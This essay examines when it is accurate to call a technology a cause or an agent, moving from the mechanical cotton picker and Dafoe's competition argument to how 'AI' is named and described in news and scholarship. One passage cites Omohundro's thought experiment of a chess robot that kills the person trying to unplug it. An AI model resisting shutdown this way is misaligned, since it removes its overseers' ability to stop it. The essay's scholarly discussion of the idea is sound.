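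"The machine's share", 41 percent, is the part of the decline in hand picking that Heinicke and Grove attribute to the falling cost of machine picking. The cost of picking a pound of cotton by machine fell by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that each 1 percent fall reduced planters' demand for hand picking by 1.02 percent, or about 4.1 percent a year in all. This lowered pickers' pay, which made hand picking a little more attractive to planters again. The economists allow for this with the elasticities of planters' demand for hand picking (0.38) and workers' supply of it (1.01), which measure how strongly each group responds to a change in pay. The net effect is a fall in hand picking of 4.1 × 1.01 / (0.38 + 1.01), or 2.98 percent a year, which is 41 percent of the actual fall of 7.2 percent a year.

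The result compares the real South with an imagined one in which machine picking never became cheaper but everything else happened as it did. The equation takes a cost as its input and describes how planters and workers responded to it, so even the largest estimate in the table measures what people did once machine picking was cheaper.

None of these figures measures migration. Grove and Heinicke warn that a hand picker who lost work might have gone north at once, moved years later or stayed in the South, and that many who stayed may have fared badly. They cite an earlier article in which Heinicke attributed to the mechanical picker alone at most a quarter of the migration of the 1950s, one decade of a movement that lasted six.

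The migration also contributed to mechanization. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* reports that the South's rural Black population fell by 21 percent between 1940 and 1950, and that growers clamoured for a harvester as a result. The economic historian Gavin Wright likewise sees the picker as a response to the shortage of workers during the Second World War. Yang (2024) argues in *Time to Accumulate* that departures between 1940 and 1970 spurred changes in the southern economy for decades afterwards.

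### What the longer sentence gains

Rewriting the sentence exposed an error of more than thirty years, which is easy to miss when a single machine is the subject of both verbs. It also showed the migrants as people who made choices, whereas in the original they are merely set in motion.

It also lets us say who is responsible. Peterson and Kislev wrote that if machinery had pushed workers out, the researchers and companies who developed it would share responsibility for the social costs. Grove and Heinicke think machinery did push workers out, and they point to public policy. Congress doubled funds for agricultural research in 1946, partly to help farmers mechanise cotton, but displaced workers got almost no help with retraining or moving.

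The method needs a stopping point because "federal farm policy" and "northern employers" are abstractions too, and one could go on to name committees, congressmen and foremen. A sensible place to stop is with people or organisations that could have acted differently and that others could hold to account. Further detail is useful only when someone is investigating a particular decision.

Nobody decided some parts of the story. Cotton prices fell by 16 percent in real terms between 1949 and 1964. Tyre makers had switched from cotton cord to rayon, foreign farmers were growing more, and growers in California and Arizona were getting about twice as much cotton from an acre as southerners did. Their choices affected the price, but none of them set it, and a planter with poor land in Alabama had to accept it much as he accepted the weather. This is the kind of situation Lukács had in mind. "Cotton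 prices fell" is a fair summary, and blaming a particular person for the price would be less accurate.

The machine also played a causal role. In the Mississippi Delta region in 1949, picking cotton by machine cost 9.4 cents a pound, compared with 11.8 cents by hand. In the southeastern states hand picking was still slightly cheaper that year, and growers there hardly used machines until about 1960. Price was not the only consideration, as the delay at Lee Wilson and Company suggests, but in 1965 the machine allowed a planter to turn away every picker and still have cotton to sell. A planter who did that in 1935 would have lost the crop.

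## When it is accurate to say that a technology caused something

Marx himself sometimes makes an abstraction the subject of an active verb. In his 2010 essay he writes that the word "technology" has eased the entry of the mechanic arts into higher learning, and readers understand that he isn't attributing intent to the word. Every general noun leaves things out, so a critic who finds reification in a sentence has to show what that sentence gets wrong. The writer may have the dates wrong, as with the cotton picker, leave out someone who could have decided otherwise, present an avoidable outcome as unavoidable, or attribute a purpose to something that has none.

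"The earthquake destroyed the city" names a cause without inventing an agent, but it can still be a poor explanation. In January 2010 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed probably more than 100,000 people in Haiti. The next month a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, which released about 500 times as much energy, killed roughly 500 people in Chile. The Haitian earthquake struck closer to a big city, but Chile had also enforced strict building codes for decades and Haiti had not. "The earthquake killed them" explains why people in Port-au-Prince died that afternoon, but it is a poor explanation of why so many did. Whether it is accurate to name a machine as the cause of something likewise depends partly on what the listener wants to know.

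### Cause, force and agent

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open relations with the United States. He returned the next year with more ships, and the Japanese government signed a treaty. A writer could bring the steamship into this story in three ways:

- "Steamships helped Perry to force Japan open." Here the device is one cause among others.
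- "Steam power was bound to open Japan sooner or later." Here technology is a force that pushes history in a particular direction.
- "The steamships wanted Japan's ports." Here the device is an agent with a purpose.

Nobody writes the last sentence, but people do offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

To show that a device was a cause, a historian needs some idea of what would have happened without it. For Japan, a rough comparison is Commodore James Biddle's visit to the same bay in 1846, when he arrived with two sailing ships and left after the Japanese refused to trade. The comparison suggests that steam mattered, but it can't show how much of Perry's success was due to his engines, because Biddle had orders to avoid giving offence and Perry was ready to make threats.

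MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, apply a similar test to the historian Lynn White's claim that the stirrup led to feudalism. Stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, which made armoured cavalry very effective. But cavalry was expensive, requiring horses, armour and years of training, so on White's account Frankish society reorganised itself to support a class of warriors with land. The stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest. MacKenzie and Wajcman conclude that other conditions were necessary, such as a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth. The English case refutes the claim that the stirrup was enough to produce feudalism. It doesn't show that the stirrup made no difference among the Franks, just as a match that fails to light in a vacuum doesn't show that matches never start fires.

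Something that has causes can also be a cause. Engineers cause a dam to exist, and if it bursts, the dam is still part of the reason the valley flooded. Some critics object that people are the real cause, because people made the device. They are right that "Technology itself has causes—human causes," as an article in the magazine of the American Historical Association (2014) puts it, but the device can still be a cause too. MacKenzie and Wajcman separate the effects of technology from its causes. They think determinism is partly right as a theory of society, because devices affect how people live together. They reject it as a theory of technology, the view that devices change by themselves and then affect society from outside.

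A defender of Marx can accept all of this for named devices. Marx complains that people treat machines as "causal agents", but machines can be causes, and the only mistake is calling them agents.

The claim that technology is a force with a direction needs much more evidence than one well-documented invention. A historian would have to show that separate societies went the same way and that those who tried another way failed or turned back, and explain why. Grammar is little help in spotting this claim, because a passage can imply it even when people are the subject of every verb. Marx opens his essay with such a passage, from a book about apes and human violence, in which our ancestors shape stone tools, tame fire, invent agriculture and eventually make motor vehicles. He treats it as typical of a story in which invention drives history, and he has a point, because the passage reads like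 steady progress along a single path.

The evidence that inventions follow a fixed sequence is disputed. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas pointed out that several people had often made the same invention independently, and they asked whether the steamboat was inevitable once there were boats and steam engines. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that such inventions often differ in important ways when examined closely. *Technological inevitability* (2008) argues against a fixed sequence by citing technologies that never fully developed, such as the ancient water mill and the Betamax video recorder.

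Neither example is very strong. Archaeologists have found many Roman water mills, including a complex with sixteen wheels at Barbegal in southern France. Betamax lost to VHS, which did the same job, so people got home video recording either way. *No True Scotland* collects premodern cases that support the more careful conclusion that technology has more viable paths than we tend to assume, though it also considers whether such cases tell us much about the modern era. It's easy to imagine a society choosing a different video cassette, but hard to imagine one building nuclear power stations before it had learned to burn coal. An invention also looks more inevitable when it is described loosely, for example as home video recording rather than as VHS.

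To show that a device is an agent, one would need evidence that it pursues a goal. For example, it might find another route when the first one fails. A steamship that runs onto a sandbank stays there, and the captain looks for another channel.

### Close up and from a distance

Historians disagree about whether technology is a force partly because they study events at different scales. In 1988 the historian Thomas Misa reviewed about ten years of writing on technology and found that writers who took a wide view gave machines a causal role in history, while those who wrote close studies did not. Business historians relied heavily on technology to explain the structure of modern companies. Labour historians, who followed events on the factory floor, described workers who changed or rejected the machines their managers brought in, or limited their effects.

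If a study's conclusion depends on its distance from events, a hundred close studies that all find human choices are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence that choices decide the outcome. Sweeping histories don't prove the opposite either. Misa was still asking in *Findings follow framings* (2009) what scholars can say when studies at different scales contradict each other. Brey (2003) also mentions how hard it is to connect the small-scale concepts of technology studies to the large categories in theories of modernity.

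Both kinds of historian can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that each of 1,000 factories has a 5 percent chance every year of buying a new machine, and that none gives it up afterward. After thirty years, about 785 of them own one. A researcher who studies one of these factories will find a local reason for the purchase, such as a cheap loan, a stubborn foreman's retirement or a strike that the workers lost. Another who studies all 1,000 will see ownership rise in a smooth curve that hardly depends on who ran any particular factory. The local reasons explain why a factory bought its machine in a given year, but not why so few factories rejected it for good.

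Misa's pattern doesn't give a defender of Marx a reason to make the machine the subject of the sentence again. "Firms throughout the industry bought the machine" is as general as "the machine swept through the industry", but it also names the buyers. A historian writing on a large scale has to summarise, but can summarise what people did. The sentence about firms still doesn't explain why nearly all of them bought the machine.

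### Competition as the driving force

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to supply such a reason in a 2015 article based on his doctoral research, and explained it again in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast. By then he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. Dafoe separates several ideas that scholars dismiss together as "technological determinism":

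- **Technological politics.** People build their aims into things. Planners gave Paris straight boulevards partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly.
- **Technological momentum.** Past investment makes a system hard to leave. Once Americans had spread their cities out around the car, dense centres for pedestrians became difficult to create.
- **Unintended consequences.** Each invention has effects that nobody foresaw, so history drifts without following anyone's plan or any fixed path.
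- **Selection by competition.** Groups that adopt effective tools displace or convert the groups that don't. This is Dafoe's own contribution.

Only selection by competition would give technology as a whole a direction. The boulevards are an example of officials getting what they wanted, and Marx would not dispute that.

Dafoe compares the large patterns of history to the tides. Imagine that some scientists explain waves by the wind and others by thrown stones, and an eccentric points out that the sea is highest whenever the Moon is overhead. The scientists would be wrong to dismiss the eccentric for not knowing how the Moon could pull water, but right to ask for a mechanism. Dafoe thinks historians can ask the same of him. One of his patterns is Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip. It is a poor match for the tides, which people don't control. MacKenzie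 and Wajcman note that the doubling period was originally a year and later eighteen months, and chip companies used the law to set their own targets.

Dafoe's mechanism starts from Lynn White's remark that a new device opens a door but compels nobody to go in. Dafoe agrees, and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Suppose one group adopts a tool that makes it richer or stronger. Its neighbours can ignore the tool for a while, but eventually they must either copy the group or lose resources to it. Many leaders copy it before they lose anything, because they can see what is coming. Nobody needs to intend the overall result.

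Small advantages add up over time. Suppose the adopters start with 10 of 100 units of output and grow by 3 percent a year, while everyone else grows by 1 percent. After a century the adopters produce 10 × 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 192 units, and the others produce 90 × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 243. The adopters' share has risen from 10 percent to about 44 percent, and it passes half about twelve years later. No one switches groups in this example, and imitation would make the change faster. The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If the adopters grew by only 1.5 percent a year, their share after a century would be about 15 percent.

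Slower growth doesn't by itself force anyone to adopt a technology. By the same numbers, the holdouts are 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start. If they like their way of life, they can carry on with it until the adopters use their greater wealth to undersell them, outbid them for land or invade them.

Japan is Dafoe's main example because this is close to what happened there. For more than two centuries the Tokugawa rulers restricted both firearms and contact with foreigners. Japanese gunsmiths still made matchlocks, and around 1820 one of them, Kunitomo Ikkansai, was building air guns, so Dafoe goes too far when he says that the Japanese lost the technology of guns altogether. But Japan had nothing to match Perry's squadron. Fifteen years after Perry first arrived, the Tokugawa government had fallen, and the new rulers soon set out to learn Western industry. Dafoe concludes that the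 Japanese had a real choice, but only as long as foreign powers allowed it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that a country on the open steppe would have had much less time.

Dafoe also cites Britain's local electricity companies, which the historian Thomas Hughes thought well suited to British ideas of democracy. Dafoe says they lasted until the Second World War made their cost unbearable and Britain adopted a national grid. The date is wrong, since Parliament legislated for the grid in 1926. The example shows commercial and wartime pressure taking effect through an ordinary political decision.

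The argument holds best over long periods, for tools that give a large advantage, and among rivals who can reach one another. It is of little use in explaining which cassette format wins or how a society safe from attack designs its towns. Dafoe accepts that military competition is much weaker now than it was for most of history, although he thinks claims about national security still influence governments. He also adds the environment as a higher level of selection, because a society may win all its wars and still exhaust the land it depends on.

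Marx could agree with most of this. His statement that "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen" is close to saying that a device merely opens a door. He also quotes the historian Alan Trachtenberg, who found the source of industrial change in "the economic necessities perceived by its owners". Dafoe adds an explanation of why owners who don't perceive those necessities tend to lose their ownership.

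A defender of Marx would reply that "competition," which forces people through doors in Dafoe's sentence, is an abstract noun too. President Millard Fillmore sent the ships in 1852, and Perry threatened to use them when he reached Japan the next year. People also make the rules under which they compete. In 1847 Parliament limited the working day of women and young people in British textile mills to ten hours. A mill owner who had done this alone might have lost business to competing mills, but the law applied to all of them.

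This reply works well inside a country with a functioning parliament but is weaker between states. No legislature had authority over both Japan and the United States in 1853, and a Japanese official who knew which Americans were responsible would have been no better able to refuse them. "Competition forced Japan to industrialise" is fair if the writer can say who the competitors were and what they would have done to a country that did not industrialise. Few people who say that technology forced a change could give those details.

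### Losing agency when no machine gains it

Dafoe counts Langdon Winner among the scholars who treated technology as a driving force with a will of its own, and the title of Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) invites that reading. But the book has a chapter on "Complexity and the Loss of Agency", and people can lose agency without any machine acquiring it. In a very large system, each person handles one part, nobody understands the whole, and those who want to change its course can't find the place to do so. Winner also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. A school does this when it teaches only what its tests can measure.

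In the power failure of August 2003, an Ohio company's operators had little real control over events, but certain managers could have prevented that loss of control. The alarm software in the company's control room had stopped working, and the operators didn't know it for more than an hour. Meanwhile, power lines sagged into trees, other lines took on the load and failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Investigators later established that the company had neglected to trim the trees and had not properly understood the condition of its own system.

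Marx would probably have given this answer, since he refers readers to Winner's book in the same footnote as Lukács. He would add that people inside a system lose different amounts of agency. A director who can close a plant keeps far more of it than a clerk who can only resign.

Both writers quote a speech that the student Mario Savio made at Berkeley in 1964, in which he told students to put their bodies upon the machine and make it stop. Marx quotes only that part. Winner's longer quotation also includes "the people who run it" and "the people who own it", which shows that Savio knew whom he was addressing even though he called the university a machine.

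Winner also offers a useful criticism of Marx's side of the argument. He complains that study after study demonstrates some effect of a technology and then concludes that it is now up to mankind to decide how to use it. "Poor mankind," he comments. Mankind has no collective procedure for making such decisions, so changing "technology will reshape work" to "humanity will reshape work" puts people into the sentence without identifying anyone who could act differently.

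### The door that closes itself

The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further than Winner and attributed a kind of agency to objects. In a 1992 essay, he discussed the hydraulic door closer and suggested working out what it does by imagining what people would have to do without it. The building's owners would have to hire a porter or teach every visitor to shut the door. The device therefore does a porter's work, but it also requires some strength from visitors, and a stiff spring is hard on small children and frail people. Latour later defined an actor as anything that changes a state of affairs by making a difference.

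Latour's method is useful for finding things that sociologists overlook, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that a door has intentions. But "making a difference" is what this section calls causing something. A defender of Marx would say that Latour states a true claim about causes in the vocabulary of agents, where a careless reader will misunderstand it. The defender would also ask who chose the stiff spring, and whether anyone had consulted the people who struggle with it.

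Latour might fairly answer that the choice of spring is also part of his story, since somebody delegated the porter's job to the device. But his definition of an actor is broad enough to include earthquakes and stirrups. The insurance company's claims program counts as an actor when it writes to a doctor for missing records, but so does the company's front door, so the definition can't help anyone decide whether the program chose to write the letter.

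## How "AI" came to be spoken of as one thing

"Technology" acquired its modern meaning gradually, through many writers, but John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955. He coined it for a proposal in which he, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon applied for money to hold a two-month research project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the next summer.

Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that the name was already a marketing term when the applicants chose it. They hoped to study programming languages, computational complexity, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves, and they needed a name that would tie these problems together and appeal to a funder. They also wanted to distinguish their work from Norbert Wiener's related work on "cybernetics". Leo Marx's "semantic void" therefore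 hardly applies, because the word "cybernetics" was available and the applicants avoided it.

The name also expressed the applicants' scientific conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture spared them from having to support it or define its terms. But scientists also call a claim a conjecture to admit that they haven't proved it. This one explains why work on artificial neurons and work on programming languages might belong together, since the field's founders shared the aim of simulating intelligence but didn't share a type of machine.

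The aim of AI research stayed the same while its methods changed. For decades most researchers tried to write out human knowledge as explicit rules, and few worked on neural networks, which learn patterns from data. Neural networks now dominate, and Levant (2025), in *The AI Fetish*, notes that the former mainstream is now called "good old-fashioned AI". The name "AI" has also gone in and out of fashion. After critical reports in 1966 and 1973, American and British funders cut their support, and many researchers kept working on speech, vision or planning without calling it AI.

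"AI" did follow "technology" closely in one respect. Its meaning shifted from a field of study to the things people make in that field, as in "The AI rejected my claim".

### Old habits with a new noun

Several of the habits that Leo Marx found in talk about technology also appear in talk about AI. People use the word "AI" for very different things. Bender's list includes programs that predict the shape of a protein, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of the same face and generate text. Nobody can picture all of these together, so people picture a robot or a chatbot. Luccioni and LaCroix report that posters at protests show killer robots, some resembling the Terminator, and that people in financial markets largely equate AI with chatbots.

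Writers often make "AI" the subject of an active verb and leave out the people behind it. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, read 31 texts by prominent commentators on technology, most of them from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Thirteen were enthusiastic about AI, ten foresaw catastrophe, five criticised both camps and three presented several views. The enthusiasts and the pessimists often described AI as a force already in motion, so people could only adapt to it or limit the damage. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that companies set this agenda and that citizens could help set it too.

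The texts were chosen by hand, so the sample can't show how common such wording is. One of them also counts against the idea that such wording hides who decides. A 2023 open letter warned of "digital minds" that nobody could reliably control, a phrase that suggests a machine with a will, but the same sentence described AI laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build them, and the signatories asked those laboratories to pause.

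The name "AI" also differs from "technology" because it already suggests an actor. "Technology" sounds like one only with a verb such as "wants" or "destroys", whereas people ordinarily credit intelligence to beings that think. Luccioni and LaCroix call "AI" a thick concept, a term that both describes and evaluates, like "cruel". If a company sells a filter for job applications as "AI", the label suggests sophistication and even authority. The label alone may lead a buyer to believe that the product judges candidates.

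Marx's final habit, in which citizens stop expecting to have a say, has not clearly recurred. Luccioni and LaCroix report that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction, and that most Americans in recent polls oppose building more. People who had given up on influencing AI would be unlikely to campaign for a moratorium. People can also identify the owners of AI systems more easily than Marx's citizen could identify who controls a power station, because anyone who complains about ChatGPT can find out that OpenAI makes it.

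### Two meanings of "autonomous"

A program can be autonomous without having a will of its own. *Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) illustrates this with a program that buys shares in the best company on the market. If two companies tie, one version of the program asks its user which to buy, while another picks the older company or tosses an electronic coin. The second version is more autonomous because it selects its action while running, based on the conditions it meets and without human help.

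People are autonomous in a different sense. They are free to choose and therefore answerable for their choices. Johnson and Verdicchio think researchers use "autonomous" in the technical sense, while the public takes it in the human sense and imagines machines with interests of their own.

They call a related mistake "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people who fund, design, launch, monitor and maintain a system. To prevent it, they propose calling the program or robot a "computational artefact" and reserving "AI system" for the artefact together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a military drone is an artefact, but an air strike also requires officers who decide to launch the drone and governments that treat what it does as an act of war.

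Johnson and Verdicchio argue mainly against a thought experiment by Steve Omohundro, in which a chess robot kills the person who tries to unplug it, because it can't play while switched off. They reply that a chess robot can only move pieces unless somebody gives it the sensors and limbs to do more, along with instructions for using them. They say the behaviour of programs that learn also stays "within the boundaries specified in the program". Their evidence is a Microsoft program that learned racial slurs from Twitter users and began to post them. Its output was unexpected, but it didn't learn unrelated skills such as using internet banking.

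This part of their argument is much weaker now, because an AI agent with a web browser and permission to run code can do a large share of what a person can do at a keyboard. The agent still has limits, but they rule out very little compared with those of a program that can only post messages.

Johnson and Verdicchio also write that an instruction must enter a robot's memory either directly from a programmer "or indirectly by means of machine learning". Trained models depend almost entirely on the indirect route, by which they can acquire behavior that nobody wrote down or wanted. When the insurance company's program writes to a claimant's doctor, it stays within the limits people set when they gave it email, but nobody could have predicted the letter from those limits alone.

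Their own definition of the field allows for this, since it describes AI research as the design of artefacts that can reach a goal even though no programmer has laid down every step. But their point about people holds as well as it did in 2017. Somebody gave the insurer's program access to email, and somebody decided not to read its letters before they went out.

### Human labour inside the machine

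Johnson and Verdicchio hope that researchers can clear up the confusion by speaking more carefully. Levant considers it a necessary result of capitalism, and extends Karl Marx's idea of commodity fetishism to AI. A model depends on the work of many people, including those who wrote its training text and those who made it fit for sale, such as the Kenyan workers who reviewed traumatic material for OpenAI for as little as $1.32 an hour. A company owns the result, and its customers experience this labour as the intelligence of a machine.

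Levant calls this illusion the "AI fetish" and says it gives machines a "phantom subjectivity". Enthusiasts and pessimists share the illusion, because both imagine an independent power that people must either harness or resist. Levant's remedy is public and democratic control of the technology, which people can't achieve by choosing better words.

This account of why people see a mind in AI would also apply to a toaster, which is a commodity that hired workers made and a company sold, yet people don't see a mind in a toaster. The difference must lie partly in what chatbots do. If a public university built a chatbot and gave it away, the chatbot would still hold a conversation, and people would probably still see a mind in it.

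Levant grants much of this. The article lists abilities that appeared in large models without anyone programming them, such as solving problems step by step, planning, and applying skills from mathematics or law in other areas. Levant calls them "theoretically unexplained yet empirically undeniable". We can trace these skills back to human labour to work out who deserves credit and perhaps payment, but that doesn't establish who or what is using them now, just as a surgeon who learned everything from teachers, textbooks and patients still makes the decisions during an operation.

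### Whether there is one thing to name

Bender raises the more basic objection that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She argues that grouping them together is part of the sales pitch. If a single thing can predict how proteins fold, play chess, translate and answer any question, it seems to learn as flexibly as a person.

Chatbots contribute most to this impression, because people make sense of fluent text by imagining the mind that produced it. Joseph Weizenbaum discovered this in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you?" His secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. Bender thinks sellers of quite different products benefit from this effect by using the same label. A manager impressed by a conversation with ChatGPT may expect too much of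 "AI" that ranks job applicants, though the two products may have little in common.

Luccioni and LaCroix divide the problem into three:

- **Referential indeterminacy.** Speakers move between methods, models, products and imagined future machines without saying so.
- **Conceptual indeterminacy.** Nobody has found a test, such as learning or reasoning, that everyone accepts for what counts as AI.
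- **Ontological indeterminacy.** The things that people call AI may have no common nature.

None of these implies the others. "Jade", for example, covers two minerals, so jade has no single underlying nature, but a jeweller can test which mineral a stone is. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A speaker who keeps changing the subject can name the product they mean, and a legislature that lacks an agreed test can write one into a statute. Wording can't give things a common nature they lack, but people may still be able to trade and regulate them, as they do with jade.

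Bender adds that the systems under the label "are all purpose-built", even if some share components. This was a fair description for most of the field's history, but it no longer fits the best-known systems. A single general-purpose model can translate a letter, summarise a contract, write a program and explain a chess opening.

Bender distinguishes three ideas of generality. In the first, a system handles new examples of its own task. In the second, one type of algorithm works for many tasks, though each trained system does only one. In the third, a machine learns as flexibly as people do. General-purpose models don't fit any of these well, because a single trained system performs many tasks, whether or not it learns as people do.

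The noun "AI" therefore refers to something more definite than it once did. Suppose that in 2015 the insurance company bought three programs from different suppliers, one to read forms, one to flag suspicious claims and one to translate letters. "Our AI" would have been a loose name for three unrelated products. If the company now uses one model for all three jobs, "our AI" refers to that model.

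This reply to Bender holds for that office but not for every use of "AI". Programs that forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins are still mostly specialised, and calling them all "AI" can make a weak argument look sound. Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who told an interviewer in 2026 that the world would use much more fossil fuel within four or five years. He added that anyone who wanted a sustainable future should "lean into AI".

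According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs that help most with climate problems are mainly small predictive ones, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres. If they are right, one kind of AI adds the emissions and another is expected to make up for them. The argument that AI will offset its own emissions would then convince only people who take the two kinds to be the same thing.

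A term can refer to something definite that isn't an agent. "The cotton picker" referred to a definite kind of machine, and that machine had no purposes. Now that general-purpose models exist, the complaint that "AI" names nothing in particular is weaker, but Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint that accounts of AI leave people out still applies.

### Critics who may strengthen what they attack

Arguing about AI may help to establish it as one thing. Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how people came to accept that AI is a thing while they dispute so much else about it. A school board, for example, might debate whether AI is good for children. One member may be thinking of a tutoring program, another of a plagiarism detector, and a third of the software that assigns pupils to schools, but by taking sides for or against "AI" they all treat it as one thing.

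Suchman concludes that controversy over AI can reinforce the ideas that it is a thing and that it acts. She doesn't deny that the techniques called AI are spreading. She asks critics to look at where particular systems are, what they do and whose politics they serve, and warns that critics who don't question the category may help to preserve it.

But people sometimes give up an idea after arguing over it. Nineteenth-century physicists argued over the ether, a medium they thought carried light, and their successors dropped it. A fuller theory would need to explain why some disputes strengthen a category and others lead people to abandon it. Suchman's remark that a stable idea of AI makes further investment possible may be part of the explanation, since no industry depended on the ether.

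Luccioni and LaCroix go further, arguing that protesters who treat AI as a single menace confirm AI companies' account of how powerful their products are. They compare public alarm over AI to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for an outcry in which the media and public figures exaggerate a small threat, usually by blaming a marginal group. In this case, they argue, company heads and investors are among the main people spreading the alarm.

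They add that companies can use the same picture to protect themselves, because if AI is unlike anything before it, ordinary rules about negligence and product safety may seem not to apply. They cite a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security failure look like a quirk of machine behaviour.

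The argument about the shield is stronger than the claim about protest because it identifies who benefits and how. Luccioni and LaCroix offer no evidence that demonstrations have raised a company's value or sales. They also describe local resistance as a response to real pressure on electricity and water supplies, which doesn't fit well with calling it a panic. Campaigners who protest against "AI" in general can still oppose a particular building at a planning meeting.

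A warning can still be true when the person giving it stands to profit. A drug company gains by reporting that its product is strong enough to be dangerous, but doctors still need to know the correct dose.

### What researchers found when they counted

Critics mostly argue from examples, which can't show how common a way of speaking is. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, devised an automatic measure of how human a machine sounds in a sentence. Take "The system must decide whether to admit the job." Their software hides the words "the system", and a language model estimates which pronouns would best fill the gap. The score is

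A = ln(P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns)),

where the human pronouns include "he" and "she" and the non-human ones include "it". At 0 the two groups are equally likely, and at 1 a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. Most sentences about machines score far below 0. The average in one random sample was −3.28, which corresponds to odds of about 27 to 1 in favour of "it".

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to 601,964 computer science and statistics paper abstracts from 2007 to 2023, and to 13,719 headlines from news articles that cited such papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, meaning that they used more human-sounding wording, even when the researchers compared them only with abstracts of papers that journalists had cited. Scores for the abstracts rose over the years, but scores for the headlines showed no significant trend.

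The measure has two weaknesses for this question. The researchers scored eight nouns, such as "model", "system" and "algorithm", but not "AI" itself. The score also reflects how a sentence sounds rather than what it claims, so a statement that large language models "don't actually think" is among their high-scoring examples.

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, from the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used software to label the role that the noun "AI" played in 49,120 sentences. They expected some roles, such as thinker or speaker, to make AI sound human.

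The share of sentences with such roles fell from 3.22 percent to 2.33 percent after the release, but their number rose from 190 to 1,011 because the sites published over six times as many articles about AI. A regular reader of the news would therefore have seen such wording more often. Part of the fall in share was due to a fashion for using image generators to age celebrities. Over a fifth of the earlier sentences came from this fashion, with headlines about what "AI thinks" someone will look like at 70.

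In their tables, "AI" was the instrument that somebody used about seven times as often as it was the agent of an intentional act. But the share of its roles in which it influenced something else, the grammar that Leo Marx complained about, rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 percent. Two annotators also read samples of sentences about danger. The share in which AI posed a broad or unspecified threat roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

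The same two annotators agreed on only about 60 to 65 percent of sentences when judging which ones made AI sound human. The one trained in computer science tended to see established technical terms where the social scientist saw human qualities. An expression such as "machine learning" had evidently become ordinary only to the computer scientist.

Newer studies also find that explicit talk of machine minds is uncommon. News From The States reports that a team searched a database of over 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" next to mental verbs such as "learns" and "understands". Mackiewicz, a member of the team, said the words appear together less often than earlier research and opinion pieces suggest.

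*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* distinguishes between describing AI as acting and describing it as thinking. Of the articles that focused on language models, 45.5 percent presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8 percent did so in explicitly mental terms. Articles focused on language models made up 9.2 percent of all AI coverage, so those with mental wording were fewer than one in a hundred. Writers evidently find it much easier to say that a language model does things than that it thinks, and removing every "thinks" and "understands" would leave most of the descriptions of it as an agent in place.

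People who work with AI don't agree on how to describe it either. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts from 2018 to 2024. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that descriptions of AI as a passive tool continued to compete with descriptions of it as a humanlike "digital mind", and that professionals used such descriptions partly to work out who was responsible for AI's effects on society.

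These counts weaken the charge that journalists constantly describe AI as a mind, but they have less bearing on Bender's and Suchman's complaint that AI is treated as one thing. "The hospital is using AI" makes AI a tool and the hospital the actor, so no test for language that makes AI sound human would flag it. But a patient who reads it still can't tell whether the hospital has bought a program that reads X-rays, a chatbot that answers the telephone or a system that decides who gets a bed.

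## Whether "AI takes over functions" hides who decides

"AI takes over functions" leaves out who decides to use AI, so a reader doesn't know whom to ask about the decision. A patient who reads that a hospital is using AI at least knows which hospital to ask. The decision-makers are fairly easy to name when the claim is about one company, but much harder to name when it is a forecast about a whole society.

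Suppose a newspaper reports that AI has taken over claims handling at the insurance company. A fuller report would state who assigned which task to which system, who sold the system, and who could reverse the decision. It might read:

> The head of claims gave all claims under $5,000 to a program that the company rents from a software supplier. The supplier runs it on an AI developer's model. The finance director then eliminated 40 of the department's 60 jobs. The board can end the supplier's contract with six months' notice.

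The short version combined the decision about how the company handles claims with the decision about who keeps a job. A company can make the first without the second. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) describes a large company that built a system to answer employees' questions from its handbook and benefits records, which gave the human resources staff more time to talk to employees about their careers. AI took over a function there too, but the article mentions no job losses at that company.

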